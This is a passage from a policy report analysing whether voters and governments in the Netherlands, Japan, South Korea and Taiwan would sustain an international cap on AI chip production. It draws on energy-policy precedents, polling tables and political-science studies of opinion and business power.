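Opposition to nuclear power had less effect on elections. In December 2012, less than two years after the accident, the Liberal Democratic Party returned to power with a large majority, although it was friendlier to nuclear power than most of its rivals and wanted to reopen the closed reactors. Voters were angry with the outgoing government and worried about the economy, and many who opposed reopening the reactors must have voted for the party anyway.

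Polls then moved towards restarts in 2022.

| Date | Pollster | For restarts (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Nikkei | 44 | – |
| March 2022 | Nikkei | 53 | 38 |
| July 2022 | Jiji | 48 | 28 |
| February 2023 | Asahi | 51 | 42 |
| December 2025 | Jiji | 45 | 26 |
| February 2026 | Asahi | 51 | 35 |

Free Malaysia Today's *Most Japanese back nuclear power for first time since Fukushima* (2022) links the nine-point rise in support in Nikkei's polls to surging energy prices and warnings of power shortages in Tokyo. Nikkei asked about restarts on the condition that safety could be ensured. World Nuclear News' *Poll finds record support for Japanese reactor restarts* reports that the 2023 Asahi poll was the newspaper's first since the accident to find a majority in favour.

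Support hasn't grown since then when each pollster's results are compared only with its own earlier ones. Jiji Press' *Over 40 Pct Back Restart of Nuclear Plants* (2025) reports almost the same result as in 2022, with slightly more people undecided. In the Asahi polls, opposition fell by seven points in three years, but the undecided share rose rather than support. Higher prices seem to have changed some minds quickly and left many other people unsure.

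Adnkronos' *15 Years On* (2026) reports that Japan's opposition Constitutional Democratic Party, which had long wanted to end nuclear power, also accepted reactor restarts when it formed a new alliance before the February 2026 election. The alliance still lost heavily in that election.

The Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 reactor, north-west of Tokyo, restarted in January 2026 after almost 14 years, becoming the 15th to return to service. Its owner, TEPCO, which also ran Fukushima Daiichi, had offered the surrounding prefecture about ¥100 billion for local projects, and this compensation helped to end the shutdown. According to Adnkronos' *2026 POLLS* (2026), the government's 2025 energy plan supported nuclear power partly because it expected AI to increase demand for electricity.

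### Export controls on chipmaking equipment

The closest precedent in the chip industry is much less dramatic. After the private agreement with the United States in January 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments each issued their own rules. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands did the same for some of ASML's deep-ultraviolet lithography machines in September. The Dutch government had already kept ASML's more advanced extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China by not granting a licence.

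In January 2024 ASML said the restrictions would affect 10% to 15% of its previous year's sales to China. That is roughly €0.7 billion to €1.1 billion, or up to 4% of the company's total sales. But Chinese chipmakers rushed to buy the machines they could still get, and ASML's sales to China rose from about €3 billion in 2022 to about €10 billion in 2024. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales also grew, from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to more than two-fifths the following year. Both companies might have sold even more without the controls, but their workers did not face a collapse in sales.

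No published poll seems to have asked Dutch or Japanese voters about the 2023 controls. Probably few voters noticed them. A week after the Dutch government published its rules, the cabinet collapsed over asylum policy, and the election campaign that autumn was mostly about migration, housing and the cost of living. Japan's next general election, in October 2024, was largely about a party-funding scandal. Neither government offered the companies compensation, and both have since tightened the controls.

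These controls show that ministers can restrict chip equipment without an electoral fight if sales keep growing, but not what would happen if sales fell, as they could under a cap that covered every customer.

### Why some limits lasted

Cost alone explains little about which limits survived. The table gives rough figures, and some are one-off costs while others recur every year.

| Limit | Rough cost | Share of one year's GDP |
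|---|---|---|
| Low output from Groningen, 2021–22 | Up to €20 billion in gas sales | 2% |
| Japan's idle reactors, fiscal 2013 | ¥3.6 trillion in fuel | 0.7% |
| Abandoning Shin-Kori 5 and 6 | 2.6 trillion won, once | 0.15% |
| Dutch controls on ASML, 2024 | About €1 billion in sales | 0.1% |
| Closing Maanshan 2 | About NT$17 billion a year | Under 0.1% |

The Maanshan figure is based on the assumption that electricity from gas costs NT$2 more per kilowatt-hour than the nuclear electricity it replaces. The most expensive limit has lasted, while South Korean citizens rejected one of the cheapest. In the illustrative calculation for South Korea, a cap lost majority support at a cost somewhere between 0.3% and 1.05% of GDP. The Dutch government accepted a cost well above that range in 2022, but by then a majority of the public accepted new drilling.

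Visible local harm helps explain the difference. Dutch people could see cracked houses on television, and in 2016, 87% believed that gas extraction caused the earthquakes. People elsewhere in the country were almost as likely as those in Groningen to want extraction to end. Voters in South Korea and Taiwan had seen from Fukushima what a nuclear accident might look like, but they had to imagine one at home.

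The Netherlands and Taiwan kept costs down by cutting production gradually. Dutch ministers lowered the gas limit year by year, and Taiwan's reactors closed one at a time as their licences expired. By the end, the remaining output was too small for its loss to cause a shock. Japan's sudden reactor shutdown was much more painful, and the government began looking for ways to reverse it almost immediately. A chip cap could work like the Dutch limits if negotiators set it slightly above current output and let growing demand make it stricter, but its cost would then rise every year instead of shrinking.

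Compensation had a more limited effect. The Dutch state paid for damaged houses, and TEPCO offered money to win local consent for a restart, but nobody compensated households for higher energy bills over the long term. Slow payments also made people angrier. DutchNews.nl's *JA21 wants Groningen gas fields kept open for emergencies* (2026) attributes the decision to seal the wells partly to the slow handling of claims and repairs. If a chip cap came with promises of compensation for Eindhoven or Hsinchu, the home of TSMC, governments would have to pay promptly or risk creating another grievance.

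Outside pressure has pushed governments both to limit these industries and to expand them. The United States persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of chip-making equipment, while the war in Ukraine increased pressure on the Dutch to produce more gas and on Japan to restart reactors. A cap would be vulnerable to the same kind of shock. If a war or blockade cut off Taiwan's chips, customers everywhere would demand more chips from South Korea and the United States, and voters who had supported the cap might well agree with them.

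The JA21 proposal suggests one way to prepare for that. Only 47% of the Dutch called reopening Groningen a good idea, but 60% wanted wells available in an emergency. The two polls used different samples and wording, but it makes sense that people would accept a limit more easily if the government could lift it in a crisis. Chip negotiators could write a similar emergency exception into a cap. They would have to define an emergency narrowly, because every chipmaker would have a reason to claim one.

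These cases may also make limits look easier to impose than they are, because governments that quietly decided against restricting an industry left no closure or referendum to study.

### How well the comparison fits AI

The energy limits mostly benefited the countries that imposed them. Closing the Groningen gas field reduces the risk of earthquakes there whether or not Norway keeps producing gas. A Dutch limit on ASML would do little for Dutch safety if other countries could build enough AI chips anyway. Dutch voters would give up income for a benefit that depended on foreign governments they can't vote out.

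The main harm that a cap is meant to prevent, human extinction, also lies in the future, so the decision to adopt a cap would have to come before the harm. Groningen's residents suffered for decades before the state closed the field, and by then they could point to thousands of damaged buildings. In South Korea and Taiwan, where the case for limits depended most on the risk of a future accident, most participants or voters favoured the reactors. Two cases can't settle whether the public would support a cap, especially as South Korea's jury was deciding whether to waste work already done, but they aren't encouraging.

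A smaller AI disaster could make the danger easier to imagine. After Fukushima, Japanese opposition to restarting nuclear reactors lasted about a decade. But to build support for limiting chips, the disaster would have to seem connected to the number of chips in the world. If an AI system shut down hospitals, voters might demand better testing and stricter liability instead, just as Japan responded to Fukushima with a new nuclear regulator and tougher standards rather than a permanent ban.

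Disagreement among experts would make a cap even harder to impose. During the years when NAM and the Dutch meteorological institute denied that gas extraction caused earthquakes, residents struggled to get anyone in The Hague to listen. Measurements eventually settled that dispute. Researchers can measure what AI models do in tests, but those results may never settle how likely a future system is to escape human control. A government might have to ask voters for the sacrifice while respected scientists were still telling them it was unnecessary.

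Rising prices could also do less to turn the public against a cap on AI chips than against limits on gas and electricity. Households notice a higher heating bill within weeks, and opinion in both Japan and the Netherlands shifted when energy prices rose. Few people buy AI chips, so higher chip prices would reach most voters slowly, through subscriptions and the cost of other companies' products, and voters might not connect those prices with a cap. Shareholders in Taiwan and South Korea would be the main exception.

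## How far opinion shapes chip policy

Few Dutch or Japanese voters seem to have noticed the 2023 export controls, whereas Taiwan has held three referendums on nuclear power. Political scientists explain such differences by how much voters care about an issue, how they react once a policy changes, and how much influence companies have when the public isn't paying attention. Each explanation applies to a different stage of an output cap.

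### When governments follow the public

Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro compared changes in American opinion with changes in policy from 1935 to 1979. The two often moved in the same direction, especially when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was salient. Rasmussen, Reher and Toshkov also found a strong link between opinion and policy on specific issues in 31 European democracies (*The opinion-policy nexus in Europe and the role of political institutions*, 2019).

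Such studies may overstate how responsive governments are, because pollsters mostly ask about issues already in the news. *Democracy's Denominator* started instead from hundreds of issues on the American policy agenda between 1947 and 2000, and found little or no link between opinion and outcomes. On the most prominent issues the link was negative, perhaps because parties and lobbies fight hardest over them.

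Even where governments respond to public opinion, its effect can be small. In Denmark, Germany and Britain, a policy with 60% support was about two percentage points more likely to pass than one with 50%. Press coverage made policy change more likely, but it didn't make governments follow the majority more closely. So a poll in which 60% of Dutch people backed a cap would do little to get one adopted. A minister would also want to know how many of the other 40% would change their vote over the cap.

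### The public as a thermostat

Opinion also reacts to what governments do. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, compares the public to a device that calls for heat when a room is too cold and stops once it is warm enough. If $P^*$ is how much of a policy people want and $P$ is how much they get, the demand for more of it, $R$, changes by

$$\Delta R = \Delta P^* - \Delta P$$

Wlezien tested this on American budgets from 1977 to 1991. Here $R$ was the share of people who said the country spent too little on something, minus the share who said it spent too much. For defence, with attitudes to the Soviet Union unchanged, the estimate was

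$$\Delta R = 11.5 - 2.7g$$

where $g$ is the percentage by which Congress raised the defence budget after inflation. At 4.3% growth, the demand for more spending stayed level. At 10% it fell by about 15 points. Fear pushed the other way, as each one-point rise in net dislike of the Soviet Union added about 1.3 points to $R$ over two years.

These estimates rest on only 15 years of data, and the model doesn't fit every policy. People reacted much less to social spending, and mostly to the total rather than to particular programmes. The model worked poorly for foreign aid and space exploration, probably because people took in little information about those budgets. At first, people would also take in little information about a cap on chips.

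Dutch opinion on nitrogen pollution, which comes largely from livestock and damages nature reserves, seems to work like a thermostat, with demand for action falling once the government acts. Kanne, Van de Koppel and Van der Schelde (2026) report in *Politieke peiling, kabinet en stikstof* that 60% of voters wanted the government to do more about the pollution in October 2021. By July 2026, a month after the cabinet announced a package of measures, only 21% did, and 34% wanted it to do less. Part of the drop came in the summer of 2022, just after an earlier cabinet published regional targets. The poll question doesn't distinguish voters who now had what they wanted from voters who had come to want less, but ministers lost support for going further in either case.

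The same poll included a measure that resembles an output cap, under which all farmers would have to keep fewer cows if the country missed its nitrogen targets. 29% were in favour and 51% were against. Support for low-nitrogen zones around nature reserves was 46%, but fell to 38% when the question added that farms there would have to close, move or innovate.

Opinion on AI might not follow the thermostat model, in which public demand for a policy falls once governments adopt it. In *The Dynamics of Public Opinion*, Coggins, Stimson and Baumgartner argue that this model fits issues that divide political parties, while changing social values produce long trends in one direction. AI risk doesn't clearly divide the parties in any of the four countries. If fear of AI is a long trend, support for a cap could keep growing after governments adopt one.

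### Business and quiet politics

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper studied how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Many people can lose their jobs in a takeover, but the public rarely takes an interest in the rules, so political parties mostly left them alone and managers had great influence over them. That influence came more from lobbying and expertise than from donations. The book's closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper 2012), concludes that business loses power as the public takes more interest in an issue.

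Business doesn't always lose public arguments. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes how Swiss business lost popular votes on executive pay and immigration, but helped to defeat an inheritance tax by presenting it as a threat to small and medium-sized firms. Chip companies could win a public argument about a cap in the same way if they stayed united and presented it as a threat to their suppliers.

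Companies that drive a country's growth have a further source of power, because governments of any party need them to keep investing. Culpepper's examples are Ireland, where successive governments looked after American technology firms, and Hungary, where the government protected German carmakers while heavily taxing foreign banks. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea have at least as strong a position.

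A cap might divide the industry, since memory makers could gain from scarcity while ASML lost orders. After the financial crisis, British banks stopped defending their common interests once they knew tough reforms were coming, and each fought for itself. Chip companies might be as willing to bargain separately if governments had already committed to a cap.

### From quiet talks to public anger

While governments negotiated a cap, few voters would follow the details, and ministers would depend on chip companies for information about costs and production. The theory of quiet politics therefore predicts that a cap would fail or be weakened before most people had heard of it. Negotiating a cap discreetly would keep angry voters out of the talks, but it would also strengthen the companies with the most to lose.

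Supporters of a cap may therefore need publicity. Culpepper told Gultasli, in *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'*, that large majorities want AI regulated but little meaningful regulation has emerged, and that scandals occasionally break such a deadlock. About 200 American bills on food hygiene failed between 1880 and 1900. In 1906, Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, about the meatpacking industry, caused an outcry that led to regulation. An AI disaster might similarly lead to a cap, but Culpepper thinks such moments interrupt business dominance only temporarily.

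Once governments announced a cap, share prices would react within hours. Finance ministries would then lower their revenue forecasts, and chipmakers would cancel new factories over the following months. As people noticed these effects, public opinion would start to turn against further tightening.

A fixed cap would also become stricter without any new decision. Suppose that demand for AI chips would otherwise grow by 30% a year.

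| Time after the cap begins | Output blocked if the cap stays fixed | Output blocked if the cap rises 20% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0% | 0% |
| 1 year | 23% | 8% |
| 2 years | 41% | 15% |
| 3 years | 54% | 21% |

In Wlezien's terms, $P$ rises every year, so support for keeping the cap falls unless people become more afraid of AI at the same pace. If the cap worked and no disaster happened, they might well become less afraid. A cap that rose gradually would lose less support, but it would also slow AI less.

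A military threat could weaken support too. Wlezien found that when Americans saw a greater Soviet threat, they wanted more defence spending and less social spending. Changes in how much social spending they wanted did not affect how much defence spending they wanted. Taiwanese or South Korean voters who felt less safe might similarly care less about AI risk and more about chip revenue, which helps pay for weapons.

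Few voters in the four countries object to a cap today because hardly anyone has heard of one. Voters can't yet react to lost jobs or tax revenue, so their silence is weak evidence that they would accept those losses. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business* argues that a policy area's salience can change. Politicians, journalists and campaigners can raise it.

Nitrogen was a technical matter of building and farming permits until a Dutch court struck down the permit system in 2019. Farmers blocked motorways with tractors, and in March 2023 their new party, BBB, won the most votes in provincial elections, which also determine who sits in the Senate. Yet that October only 6% of voters named nature or nitrogen as a political priority. A small, angry group had changed Dutch politics over an issue most voters cared little about. By July 2026, however, BBB had only about 1% support in Kanne and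 colleagues' poll. A government that could wait out the first protests against a cap might find the opposition weaker afterwards.

### How much AI matters to voters

The best figures on salience come from the Netherlands, where Kanne and colleagues asked 2,120 members of an online panel how worried they were about various developments and to choose up to three issues that politicians should deal with first.

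| July 2026 (%) | Very or somewhat worried | Among top three priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | 78 | 40 |
| Immigration | 68 | 30 |
| Climate change | 63 | 18 |
| Rise of AI | 64 | At most 10 |

The last figure is for "digital safety", a category that combined AI with fake news and phishing, so the figure for AI alone must have been lower. Dutch people were about as worried about AI as about climate change, but much less likely to want politicians to deal with AI first.

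Digital safety had been a priority for only 1% in October 2025. The rise may be smaller than it looks, because respondents named more issues overall in 2026 and the share naming prices tripled, which suggests the pollsters changed how they asked. The 2026 poll came before that September's warnings about AI, so the current figure could be higher.

Only 3% named employment, and 7% named the economy or public finances. In February 2021, during the pandemic, those shares were 11% and 18%. Dutch voters may therefore see the economic cost of a cap as unimportant now, but that could change quickly if people started losing their jobs.

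No published ranking of voters' priorities in Japan, South Korea or Taiwan seems to list AI risk separately. In a poll that included Japan, Public First asked about concerns for the next five years, not what politicians should do first. Election campaigns give a rougher idea of voters' priorities.

| Latest national election | Main issues | How AI came up |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, October 2025 | Housing, immigration, health care | An industry to support |
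| Japan, February 2026 | Prices, tax on food, security | An industry to support |
| South Korea, June 2025 | Martial law, the economy | Promises of huge investment |
| Taiwan, January 2024 | China, housing, wages | Fake videos, industry |

Catastrophic risk doesn't seem to have been a major issue in any of these campaigns. Lee Jae-myung won South Korea's presidency after promising 100 trillion won (about $70 billion) of public and private investment to make the country one of the world's top three in AI. The main conservative candidate also promised large investments. Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) treats AI and chips as strategic industries. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, promised in 2024 to make the country an "AI island".

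Dutch parties also tended to see AI as an opportunity. *Innovatiemonitor 2025* (2025), from the Dutch research institute TNO, notes that the centrist New Social Contract wanted to strengthen the country's leading position in AI and several other technologies. In parliament's question time in May 2025, the minister discussed AI mainly as a matter of funding and focus, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragenuur* (2025). *Kwesties voor het kiezen* (2025), an analysis of ten manifestos by the government research agency SCP, covered seven themes, but not AI. This is weak evidence about the parties, because SCP chose the themes.

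No government in the four countries has a mandate for a cap, and several leaders would have to go back on a promise of growth to support one. But no large party seems to have campaigned against a cap, so party leaders could still support one without breaking an explicit promise about it.

### Routes from opinion to policy

The current Dutch cabinet is a coalition without a majority. Its parties, the liberal D66, the conservative VVD and the Christian democratic CDA, won 66 of the 150 seats in the lower house, so they need ten more votes to pass a law. PRO, the merged green and labour party, could supply those votes with its 20 seats. The right-wing JA21 won nine, which would leave the cabinet one vote short. Kanne and colleagues warn that more deals with PRO could drive away voters on the right. A cap might therefore get through parliament but reduce support for the VVD.

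The Dutch cabinet has little public support. *Veel kiezers ontevreden over kabinet, meet Ipsos I&O* (Dagblad010, 2026) reports that 18% of voters were satisfied with it in September and about 70% were dissatisfied. *Ipsos I&O-zetelpeiling* (Van de Koppel, 2026) reports that satisfaction hit a new low in November, after a four-day crisis that nearly ended the coalition. Dutch governing parties usually lose support at elections anyway. Huijsmans, Harteveld and colleagues report in *Veelstemmig*, the national study of the 2025 election, that coalition parties lost more seats that year than in any other election except those of 2002, 2017 and 2023.

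The European Union could ease some of the pressure on Dutch ministers. It has exclusive power over trade policy, although member states can restrict exports for security reasons. An international cap would probably need EU approval, and parts of it might need approval from every member state. Dutch voters could then blame the EU, which most of them trust on AI, but opponents in other countries could also try to block the agreement.

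South Korea's president serves a single five-year term. President Lee Jae-myung can't run again, so he could accept a cap that voters disliked. His party also has a majority in parliament, but its candidates would have to defend the cap in the 2028 parliamentary election. Protest can come much sooner. In April 2008, two months after taking office, President Lee Myung-bak agreed to reopen the market to American beef. Few people had followed the import rules before then, but fear of mad cow disease brought huge crowds onto the streets of Seoul, and by June the government had gone back to Washington to negotiate tighter limits.

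The president's party has no majority in Taiwan's legislature, so the Kuomintang and the Taiwan People's Party can together block a law that implements a cap. Their supporters were much less happy than the president's about TSMC's American investment. The two parties could also let the government take the blame for a cap. If opponents forced a referendum on the same day as an election, higher turnout would help them reach the quarter of eligible voters they need, as it did in 2018.

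Japan's government has the most freedom in parliament. The LDP won more than two-thirds of lower-house seats in February 2026, and the constitution lets the lower house approve a treaty even if the upper house rejects it. The main obstacle would be the party's ties to industry. Japan's largest business federation encourages its members to donate to the LDP, and in 2021 LDP politicians formed a parliamentary group to promote the chip industry, with two former prime ministers as advisers. Equipment makers such as Tokyo Electron could therefore raise objections to a cap within the party long before voters objected.

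The LDP has previously overruled farmers, who are among its closest allies. In 2012 it campaigned against joining talks on a Pacific trade agreement that would abolish all tariffs, which farmers feared. It joined the talks the next year, protected rice and some other products, promised farmers support and ratified the agreement in 2016. A determined Japanese prime minister could perhaps treat the chip industry similarly, but the trade agreement opened new markets for exporters, whereas a cap would offer no obvious gain to another industry.

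### Why voters could still end a cap

Ministers might be able to negotiate a cap without much public interest, but keeping it in force would be harder. A binding treaty normally needs parliamentary approval, which gives opponents a date to organise around. South Korea signed a trade agreement with the United States in 2007 but did not ratify it until 2011, after an opposition politician set off tear gas in the chamber. In 2014 Taiwanese students occupied their legislature for more than three weeks to protest against a trade agreement with China, and the agreement never took effect.

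Governments can sometimes ratify an agreement that voters dislike. In 2016, 61% of voters in an advisory Dutch referendum rejected an EU agreement with Ukraine. The government obtained extra assurances from other EU leaders and ratified it the following year. But Dutch households lost little from that agreement, so ratifying it despite the vote was easier than ratifying a costly cap would be.

Compensating the people harmed by a cap would also make the cap hard to keep from the public. A government that wanted to help ASML's suppliers or buy out a chip factory would need parliament to approve the money, possibly every year. The Dutch cabinet already struggles to get its ordinary budget through both chambers.

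Elections are the biggest long-term danger. All four countries are due to hold at least one national election by 2030. If each had a 90% chance of keeping the cap after its next election, and these chances were independent, the probability that all four would keep it would be

$$0.9^4 \approx 0.66$$

If the four countries decided independently, the chance that all of them would still keep a cap on chip production after two elections each would be about 0.43. In practice, one country's departure would give the rest a reason to leave, while a shared fear of AI could hold them together. The cap might survive without one of the four, but perhaps not if Taiwan left and resumed unlimited production.

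An agreement could slow withdrawal, for example by requiring two years' notice, but a future government could still ignore it. Supporters of a cap would do better to win over the main opposition parties before signing than to gain a few more points in the polls, since those parties may be in power when the cap begins to hurt.
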